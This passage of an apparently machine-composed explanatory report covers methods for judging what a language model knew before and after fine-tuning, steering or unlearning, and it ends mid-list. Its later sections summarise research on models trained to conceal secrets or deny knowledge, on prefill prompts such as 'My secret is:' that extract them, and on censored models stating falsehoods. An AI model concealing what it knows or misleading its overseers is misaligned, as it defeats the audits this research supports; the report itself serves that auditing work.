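# Establishing What a Language Model Knew Before and After Fine-Tuning, Steering or Unlearning

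## What is claimed when someone says a model already knew something?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually alter it. They may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), change its internal state while it runs (activation steering), or try to remove something it should not contain (unlearning). People tend to describe the result by comparing the model before and after the change. They say that it "already knew" how to do something before fine-tuning, that it "has forgotten" something, or that steering "revealed" what it knew all along. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes one such comparison in its title. A base model has had only its first training, while a thinking model has been trained further to write out its reasoning.

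A claim that a model already knew something compares the original model, before an intervention such as fine-tuning, with the changed model that resulted. Often only the changed model is still available to examine, and testing it usually can't settle the question, because "already knew" combines several claims that need different evidence.

### Weights, activations and outputs

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes how the model gets from input to output. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers updates these vectors one layer at a time, so that each vector reflects the tokens around it, and the final layer converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software running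 the model then picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers inside the layers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, a program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole body of text. Whatever the model retains from that text is in the weights. The activations are the vectors that the layers compute for one particular input. The output is the text the model produces, which depends on the weights, the prompt and the random choice of each token. Anyone who cites an answer as proof of what a model knew is therefore making a claim about the weights based on text that the prompt and the random choice also affected.

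### What each intervention alters

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) describes the main types. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Full fine-tuning is hard to undo, so the original model can be recovered only if someone saved a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights.

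Activation steering leaves the saved weights alone and alters the activations during a run. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, write the basic operation as

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, $v$ is a steering vector worked out beforehand, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. The later layers process $h'$ in place of $h$. A common way to obtain $v$, according to *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to run the model on two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one group's average activations from the other's. Setting $\alpha$ to zero brings the original model back, which makes steering the easiest of the interventions to check against its "before".

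*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector at a layer is mathematically the same as changing that layer's bias, which is a constant the layer already adds and one of the model's parameters. So although steering leaves the stored weights alone, a steered model computes what a slightly edited model would compute. It therefore belongs with the changed models, and its answers are primarily evidence about the model as steered.

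Unlearning normally alters the weights too, aiming to remove a forget set (the data to remove) while preserving a retain set (the data to leave intact). *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes methods that lower the probability of text containing the unwanted knowledge, methods that train the model to refuse questions about it, and methods that train it to give a substitute answer. Deleting the data and training again from scratch would yield a retrained reference model that never saw the material, but *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this impractical for large models because of the computation involved. Methods that avoid full retraining don't guarantee that the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) warns that a model can stop producing the information while its weights still contain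 it.

### Four claims about one fact

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a conveniently small example: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949? The answer is 1948, and nobody could work that out from general knowledge. Someone who says that a model "already knew" it, or "still knows" it, may be asserting any of the following:

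1. The original model knew it.
2. The original model said it.
3. The changed model still knows it.
4. The intervention caused the difference between them.

The word "still" in the third claim implies the first claim. Without "still", the third claim is only that the changed model knows the fact now, which a test of the changed model can address. Read this way, each claim can be true while the other three are false. In the table, "encoded" means that the weights hold the fact, and "expressed" means that the model gave 1948 as its answer on the occasion in question. For simplicity, any model that encodes the year is assumed to be able to recall it however the question is worded.

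| The only true claim | Before: encoded / expressed | After: encoded / expressed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model knew it | yes / no | no / no | Nobody asked the original model. The developer fine-tuned it on recipes and also compressed the weights to save memory, and the compression destroyed the fact. |
| The original model said it | no / yes | no / no | The original model had an even chance of hitting the right year, and did. The changed model had the same chance and missed. |
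| The changed model knows it | no / no | yes / yes | The developer fine-tuned the model on recipes, then separately trained it on an encyclopedia, which supplied the year. |
| The intervention caused the difference | no / no | no / yes | The original model always answered 1949. A steering vector built from texts containing "1948" pushed that year into the answer. |

The steering case is less contrived than it may look. Ye and colleagues tested this sort of content insertion by steering models to mention coffee, cats or music in reply to unrelated questions, and with well-chosen vectors it often worked. A model steered towards "1948" might give that year for the founding of Rome as well.

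In real cases, several of the claims are usually true at once, and it is hard to tell which combination holds. Suppose a model gives the wrong year before fine-tuning and the right one afterwards. Fine-tuning may have made a year already encoded in the weights easier to retrieve, which is elicitation, or it may have added the year, which is teaching. The outputs are the same either way. Only the "before: encoded" entry differs, and that entry describes the original model, which may no longer exist. Unlearning raises a similar problem when a model stops giving the right year, because the weights may still encode it.

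### Why the fourth claim needs two models

A claim that an intervention caused a difference depends on what would have happened without it. For a fine-tuned or steered model, the closest available stand-in is the original model, tested with the same prompts and settings. If something else also changed, as with the compressed weights above, the same change should be made to the original model before the two are compared. A model that is only guessing will get a two-choice question right half the time, so one answer from each model proves very little.

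*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) shows how testing only one of two models can mislead. The researchers studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point. They computed a steering vector from the base model's activations alone. Adding it to the reasoning-tuned model made that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. From the first result alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that the base model already knew how to backtrack. The base model had a representation that fine-tuning later connected to the behaviour, so "it was already there" is true of the representation but not of the behaviour.

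Deeb and Roger use a different counterfactual, in which the fact varies and the intervention stays put. Imagine that the WHO had been founded in 1949 and that all the training text had said so. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, the weights afterwards should not be predictably different from the ones we actually have. In their notation, $\theta$ stands for the weights after training, $U$ for the unlearning procedure and $Y$ for the correct answer, which they treat as a random variable, and removal means

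$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If it is zero, no method could recover the year from the unlearned weights. This standard establishes whether the changed model still encodes the fact, but it doesn't establish who or what removed it. It also makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess, which is why the example compares 1948 with 1949 rather than with 1066.

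### Whether "know" should be taken literally

Some philosophers would object, before any testing, that a model doesn't necessarily know a fact just because its weights contain the fact and people can extract it. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) observes that a reader can learn about the world from a dictionary, yet it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. Knowing requires believing, and a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Pre-training, the first long round of training, selects internal states for how well they help predict text, whether or not the text is true. The paper therefore concludes that models with only this training generally lack beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthfulness might give them beliefs.

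If the argument is right and we read "know" literally, a base model trained on ordinary text knew nothing before fine-tuning, even if it answered every question correctly, and no experiment on its weights could show otherwise. But there would still be a fact about whether 1948 was stored in the model, just as we can ask whether a word was in last year's edition of a dictionary without supposing that the dictionary understood it. The argument counts against describing the model as knowing things, but we can still compare what it contained before and after fine-tuning.

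People who agree that models can know things may still disagree about which things they know. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applied several philosophical definitions of knowledge to a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. It doesn't know that platypuses are mammals if knowledge requires consistency with everything else it believes, but it does under a looser definition that requires only mostly correct predictions on relevant matters. Fierro and colleagues also asked about a hundred academics whether language models currently know anything. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. Those opinions were about the models of 2024, but the disagreement was largely about what "know" means, so better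 models won't necessarily resolve it.

Keeling and Street defend three separate claims about credence, or degree of confidence. One is that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. The phrase can't be shorthand for the probability of the next token, since researchers also attribute to models confidence in propositions that aren't about the next token. Nor does it just mean "we can extract a useful number", since many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states and worry about models that merely imitate a well-calibrated person.

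Keeling and Street are more guarded about whether models have credences. They consider it plausible but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models report about themselves, because training teaches models to mimic human language. They give more weight to experiments in which a small classifier, given only a model's activations, predicts better than chance whether a statement is true. Even these experiments show only that the activations carry information about truth, which is not enough to establish that the model has graded beliefs.

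Their doubts about measurement matter most for before-and-after comparisons. Researchers estimate confidence by asking the model for a number, by counting how often it repeats an answer, or by reading off the probability of a token such as "Yes". All of these can depend on the user's choices. Take temperature, a setting $T$ that controls how sharply the model favours its leading candidates. The last layer gives each candidate token a score $x_k$, and the probability of that token is

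$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}.$$

Suppose "1948" scores one point above "1949" and no other token is possible. At temperature $T=1$ the model answers 1948 about 73% of the time, at $T=0.5$ about 88%, and at $T=2$ about 62%. A careless researcher could report that fine-tuning had raised the model's confidence from 62% to 88% when only the temperature had changed and the weights were the same. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at $T=1$ with no tokens excluded as the least distorting choice, though they see no positive reason to trust that the resulting frequencies track a credence. Token probabilities are also hard to interpret because "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes, it is unclear what to do with "probably", and rewording the question shifts all the numbers.

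More recent evidence addresses part of this worry. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each of several models 16 differently framed prompts about the same case, for instance whether a patient has kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much less well for weaker ones. A strong model's answers are therefore consistent with each other in the way we would expect if they came from a belief, though Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that this is belief. They also found, in two models, that about half of the variation in answers to a given case came from the reasoning the model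 happened to generate first, so such a test partly measures the particular run rather than the weights.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a pragmatic definition of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. This report uses "know" in a similarly modest sense, based on what a tester can check and implying nothing about belief or understanding. As defined in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model encodes a fact if at least one suitable context that does not contain the answer brings the fact out. It knows the fact if it also recalls it correctly across differently worded questions. A record of the conversation can settle the separate question of whether the model expressed the fact on a particular occasion. An unlearned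 model that produces the year 1948 only under one special prompt encodes the fact without knowing it, so it is wrong to say either that it has forgotten the fact or that it still knows it.

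## How can we tell whether a model knows a fact?

The obvious way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask it. A right answer is good evidence that it does, if nobody could have guessed the answer. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model can encode a fact without expressing it. Most of the difficulty is therefore in interpreting failures.

### Asking in several ways

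Calderon and colleagues turned their definitions of "encoded" and "known" into a test that works on any model that accepts text. One of their examples is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they give the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the club's name and let it continue. The fact probably appeared in a passage like this in the training data, so the prompt gives about as much help as possible without revealing the answer. A second encoding test keeps the passage but ends with a direct question. To test knowledge, they remove the passage and ask four questions. They ask where Oasis played their first gig in two different wordings, and use the other two questions to test the reverse, which band first played at the Boardwalk.

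The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1, and another model marks the answers. The grade for a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. (The few answers that are only partly right, or that the marker can't assess, don't count.) If $E_f$ is the set of encoding tests for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the set of bare questions, then

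$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\; g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\; g(q) > 0.5.$$

Here $\exists$ means "for at least one" and $\forall$ means "for every". Suppose a model completes the passage correctly seven times out of eight, and answers the four bare questions correctly eight, seven, six and four times out of eight. It encodes the fact but doesn't know it, because its grade on the last question is exactly 0.5 and the grade must be above 0.5. The threshold is a convention, though Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold under other thresholds.

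They also ran the knowledge questions with and without "thinking", meaning reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. They never allowed thinking in the encoding tests, since a model might then work out a fact that it doesn't store. The combinations give five knowledge profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
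| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The full study used 2,150 facts and 13 models, from the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected about 4.5 million answers. The frontier models encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 25–33% of them (26–34% in the paper's results section). With thinking, the thinking-optimised models recalled 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly.

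The more likely explanation for that last figure is that thinking helps models recall facts they already store, rather than deduce the answers. Calderon and colleagues doubt that the models deduce them, because thinking recovered at most about 20% of the facts that the models did not encode, and because a fact like the Oasis one doesn't follow from other facts.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Nearly every model did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when the questions came with four options to choose from. A tester who asked only reverse questions about obscure subjects, without options, would badly underestimate what such a model has encoded.

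These results are about Wikipedia facts, which are fairly prominent, so we shouldn't expect 95% encoding for the contents of a private database. A model may also encode a fact but fail both encoding tests. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of their "inference without encoding" cases.

### Degrees of knowing

A second scheme, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), uses four categories. The tester asks the model the same question many times, each time after a different set of worked examples. For each set, the tester records the model's top answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token) and also samples some answers at random. The shares below come from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which used 20 sets of examples.

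| Category | Top answer | Randomly sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | 46.6% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 5.3% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 15.8% |

About a fifth of the facts never appeared as the model's top answer, but random sampling produced a quarter of those. The MaybeKnown row matters more in practice, because for nearly a third of the facts, whether the model seemed to know the fact depended on which worked examples came before the question. If someone tests the original model with one prompt and the changed model with another, some of these facts will seem to appear or disappear even though the model's knowledge of them hasn't changed.

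The two schemes can classify the same fact differently. SLiCK varies the examples but keeps the question the same, so a model may fail a reverse question about a HighlyKnown fact, which then wouldn't count as known in Calderon and colleagues' sense. Whether a fact is labelled "Unknown" also depends on how many times the tester asks. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$ each time, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all miss is $(1-p)^n$. For a fact that surfaces 1% of the time, eight attempts will all miss about 92% of the time, and a hundred will all miss about 37% of the time. One wrong answer is therefore very weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. A long run of wrong answers shows that the model rarely produces the fact under that prompt, but it might still do so under another.

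### Knowledge that stays inside

If outputs can miss so much, it is natural to look at the activations instead. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs reveal. To compare the two, they needed a measure that works for both, and they chose ranking. Collect plausible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and let a scoring method $S$ give each one a number. The model's knowledge for that question, according to $S$, is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

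$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

An external scoring method can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. For example, it might score an answer by the probability that the model generates it, or by the probability that the model replies "True" when shown it. An internal method can use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gets a higher average $K$ than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

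One test question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model, Gemma 2 9B, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" about 0.01. Ranking the answers by these probabilities put the right answer first in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model to verify each answer did so in five. A classifier applied to the model's activations ordered all eight correctly, and it scored "Volvo Buses" highest, although the model had not generated that answer once in 1,000 attempts.

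Across about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the internal method beat the best external one by a relative 40% on average. At that gap, an external score of 0.5 would correspond to an internal score of 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

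Knowledge counts as hidden only if the internal method beats every external method tried, so the result depends on which external methods the researchers chose. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, with one wording per question, because testing each question already took a lot of computation. Calderon and colleagues suspect that the model would express much of this apparently hidden knowledge in the right context. The two groups' findings are compatible, but the groups would describe the bus differently. Under the definition used here, a fact is "encoded" only if some prompt can elicit it, so a classifier's success is a reason to keep looking for such a prompt.

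Some of the classifier's success may also come from its own skill rather than from what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on other questions about manufacturers, spouses, authors and record labels, and kept the test facts out of its training data, so it can't have memorised the answer about the bus. But it could have learned a shortcut, such as preferring company names that repeat a word from the question. People have worried about this problem for as long as they have used such classifiers.

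### What a probe learns by itself

A classifier of this kind is called a probe. To build one, researchers run the model on many examples, save the activations from one layer, label each example (say, as true or false), and train a small program to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. If the probe predicts the labels of new examples well, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. However, the probe can learn the task itself during training, and a powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that only record which words were in the input.

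Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a neat way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech, with 45 possible labels. Then they made a control task by drawing a random label for every word in the vocabulary. "Cat" might always be a 17, for instance, whatever the sentence. Nothing about English could help a probe here, so it had to memorise the list. They defined

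$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task, but it also got 92.8% of the random labels right, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Judged by accuracy alone, the network would have been the better probe. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten, it lost almost no accuracy on real parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

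*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still gives the formula as the standard baseline. But the formula assumes that activations can't contain any information about random labels, so success on the control task must come from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. In that study, a probe built from prompts got 74% of the random labels right. It would have ranked worst by selectivity among the probes compared, but a different check had supported the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity makes the result hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the property.

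Random labels are also a less useful control for facts than for grammar. In grammar tasks, a word like "cat" appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can score well by memorising its label. Memorised labels don't help a probe that is tested only on new facts, but it can still exploit shortcuts like the repeated word. The better control is a model known to lack the fact. If the same probing procedure finds the fact in that model too, the probe or the question is supplying it. Such a model is rarely available for ordinary facts, but researchers can make one by inventing facts and teaching them to only one of two otherwise identical models.

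### Turning activations into sentences

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Activation verbalizers can potentially answer a wider range of questions, because they use a second language model to describe the first one's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a recent version, in which the second model is called the oracle. Its prompt contains a question in ordinary English and a row of placeholder tokens. Researchers insert rescaled activation vectors from the target model at the placeholders while the oracle runs, and the oracle writes an answer. Its training tasks include predicting the text around an activation and answering questions about the target's instructions. In principle, one could insert a model's activations and ask the oracle what that model knows about the World Health Organization.

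The oracle is a language model too, though, and may itself know when the WHO was founded. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two older verbalizers for this problem: LIT, which is trained for the job, and Patchscopes, which uses an ordinary model as it is. Li and colleagues used questions like those that earlier studies had treated as evidence that verbalizers work, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the describing model the original text and the question, without any activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT were each right 64% of the time, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both. Success on these questions therefore couldn't show that a verbalizer was reading anything from the target model beyond the words in the target's input.

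Li and colleagues then invented people, with details such as their countries and favourite foods, and fine-tuned a target model on their biographies, which the describing model never saw. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the details fitted stereotypes about the names, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the people before training the target. When the details were made-up words, both verbalizers scored zero on everything. The target had learned the biographies in each case, so LIT's 72% seems to have come mostly from the describing model guessing countries from names.

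The reverse experiment is more worrying for anyone studying a model's past. The describing model had learned the invented biographies and the target had not, so a faithful verbalizer should have found nothing. LIT still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some answers would be right by chance. LIT's 12% for countries is close to what guessing would give, but 45% is far too high. The activations presumably carried the person's name, and the describing model supplied the details it had learned. Someone who used such a tool on an original model could therefore attribute to it a fact that it had never contained.

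Some of these failures may not be due to the verbalizers. On a simpler version of the invented data, an ordinary linear probe identified the attributes only 18–38% of the time, so the activations may have contained little information about them. The experiments also used fairly small models. Still, the newer tools have related problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle can fail to mention a concept that is present in the activations. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that an oracle's descriptions come with no measure of confidence. They got more accurate answers and better confidence estimates by listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one. That method suits a question like "1948 or 1949?",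 but it doesn't help an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, propose using one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and a separate model to answer questions using only that reconstruction. Their method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general meaning than the strongest alternative, and up to 9 points more of the detail. A person can also check whether the answer is in the reconstruction, which makes invented details easier to catch. But the method mainly recovers the text that went into the target model. Li and colleagues' main objection was that verbalizers describe the input when we want to know what the model adds to it, and a more accurate reconstruction doesn't resolve that.

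### Practising on planted secrets

All of these methods need testing on models whose knowledge is not in doubt. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. A second model follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, without revealing the instruction. The third tailors its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. The researchers confirmed that each model used its secret, then gave a smaller model the results of various extraction methods and had it guess the secret.

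The best methods needed no access to the activations. One was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish the sentence. Methods like this succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and for the user's gender, though random guessing would get the gender right half the time, and the guesser had five attempts at the instruction. They worked much less well on Taboo, whose training had strongly suppressed the secret word itself. Asking for the word in another language helped.

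Methods that read the activations also improved the guesses, but by less. This is partly because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then the activations may not contain it. Activation methods have this limit in general, because most of what a model's weights contain plays no part in processing any one input. Researchers who search an unlearned model's hidden states for leftover knowledge may therefore miss it.

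Two details of the study are worth copying. Cywiński and colleagues also ran their activation methods on the original models, before fine-tuning. The extracted information did not help the guesser there, apart from a slight signal in the Base64 case, where the original model could already decode a little. Li and colleagues' results show why this control is needed. Cywiński and colleagues also corrected a mistake from an earlier draft, in which they had trained the Taboo and gender models on almost nothing but the secret. This left traces of the secret throughout the activations and made activation methods look unrealistically good on Taboo. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed the effect.

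In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. On addition problems, for example, the mistake was to accept sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would repeat the mistakes, whereas one that had found a representation of the truth would stay correct.

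They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, and then calculated how much of the distance between Bob's performance and Alice's each probe recovered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{Alice}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice. So these models still represented the right answer when they gave the wrong one.

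The result varied with the layer, the fine-tuning method and the prompt format. Probes on the middle layers tended to track the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Recovery was a little lower when the researchers had fine-tuned all the weights instead of using LoRA. One unsupervised method recovered 67% of the gap in Mistral 7B when every prompt had the same format, but none of it when the formats varied. Some probes with random weights also separated true from false reasonably well once the researchers had chosen which end of the scale to call "true". A modest score from a trained probe is therefore weak evidence of knowledge unless random probes score clearly lower.

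Good results on planted secrets may not carry over to knowledge that a model learned in the usual way. A short burst of fine-tuning might store a secret where it is unusually easy to find, or train the model to conceal it unusually weakly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) uses a more natural case: Chinese open-weight models, whose developers train them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, Qwen3 models often answer falsely but occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have at least some of the facts.

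The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 such questions. Several methods made the answers more truthful. The most reliable were letting the model continue plain text without the usual chat formatting, showing it examples of truthful answers first, and fine-tuning it on honest answers about unrelated subjects. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was false detected falsehoods nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. This test involves judging a piece of text, so it doesn't show that a model can report on its own past. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected falsehoods about as well and took less compute.

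Much of what worked on the planted secrets also worked on the Qwen3 models, including writing the start of the text and letting the model continue. The details carried over less reliably. Starting the model's reply for it had worked well on two of the three planted secrets, but it made one of the Qwen3 models state more falsehoods. No method eliminated false answers. A perfect score is also harder to define, because the list of more than 1,500 true facts came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen3 may never have learned some of them. When no method brought out a fact, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was suppressing it or had never learned it.

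## Which records show what the original model said?

Cywiński and colleagues still had the original models, so they could run their extraction methods on them. People who argue about what a chatbot said last year usually have less to work with. The developer may have replaced the model, leaving only some mixture of logs, related models, training data and people's memories, which differ a lot in what they can establish.

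| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Saved checkpoint, rerun on the same prompts | How often the original model gives an answer, even to questions nobody asked at the time | What it said on a particular past occasion |
| Dated logs with the prompt, model version and settings | What it said on those occasions | Whether it knew things that it didn't say |
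| A sibling, such as the base model behind both versions | What their shared training probably supplied | What the original model's later training added or removed |
| The training corpus | Whether the model had a chance to learn the text | Whether it learned the text or ever repeated it |
| Screenshots and recollection | That someone probably saw such an answer | How common the answer was, and what prompt and settings produced it |

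The checkpoint comes first because it is the only record of the original model that allows new experiments. If nobody asked about the World Health Organization in 2024, the logs from that year won't help, but a tester can still run Calderon and colleagues' encoding tests on the checkpoint. A log is better evidence for the narrower claim that the model told a certain user "1949" on a certain day. Rerunning the checkpoint only produces new random answers, so if 1% of them are "1949", the user's story is possible but unconfirmed.

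Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*, describes a legal complaint over GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. The complaint includes transcripts of the model's conversations with a man who later killed himself. If authentic, they are direct evidence of what GPT-4o wrote to him. Finding out how readily it wrote such things to people in general would require the model itself or a much larger and less selective set of logs. Screenshots are weaker evidence than these transcripts because they usually omit the earlier conversation and any hidden instructions, and because people tend to post surprising answers.

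### Differences that appear when nothing has changed

Two sets of answers from the same model will differ somewhat by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this difference by having 40 model configurations each answer 180 questions twice, on matters such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed. The share of acceptable answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. Moving an unmodified model to a different server also shifted its score by up to about 3 points.

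For rare answers, the number of samples needed is larger than most people would guess. Suppose the original model gives some answer 5% of the time and the changed model gives it 15% of the time. If a tester collects $n$ independent answers from each, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. As Kaplan notes, this requires the difference to be 2.8 standard errors. Here the difference is 0.10, so

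$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.10^2} \approx 137.2,$$

which means 138 answers from each model. With only 20 from each, the model with the higher rate would fail to come out ahead about a fifth of the time.

If the original model is gone, the tester can't collect more of its answers, and new answers from the changed model only partly make up for this. With 50 logged answers from the original model, the tester would need about 390 from the changed one. With 37 or fewer, no number of new answers would be enough by this standard. The formula is an approximation that gets rougher for small samples, and it treats every answer as independent. Answers to six rewordings of one question aren't independent, so Kaplan calculates the error from the number of distinct questions.

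The wrong settings can also hide a real change. Kaplan fine-tuned a model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with a second copy fine-tuned only on correct advice, so that any general effect of fine-tuning would cancel out. When both models reasoned before answering, their scores on the self-interest questions differed by 1.2 points, which is well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same two models differed by 30 points. A log that doesn't record the reasoning setting is therefore a poor baseline, however many answers it contains.

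The prompt's format can have a similarly large effect. Developers train chat models on text with a fixed layout, called a chat template, in which special markers that the user never sees show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A base model has no such template and continues raw text, so comparing a base model with the assistant built from it usually changes the format along with the weights.

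### One sentence traced through training

Chatbots often say that, as AI language models, they have no feelings. Whether a model already said this before it became an assistant is a question about an original model, and Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, answered it for two families of small models whose developers had published the intermediate checkpoints. The developers of Pythia trained it on the Pile, a corpus that people assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. The developers of OLMo 2 used more recent text and also released the model after each of three later stages:

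1. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example dialogues.
2. Direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.
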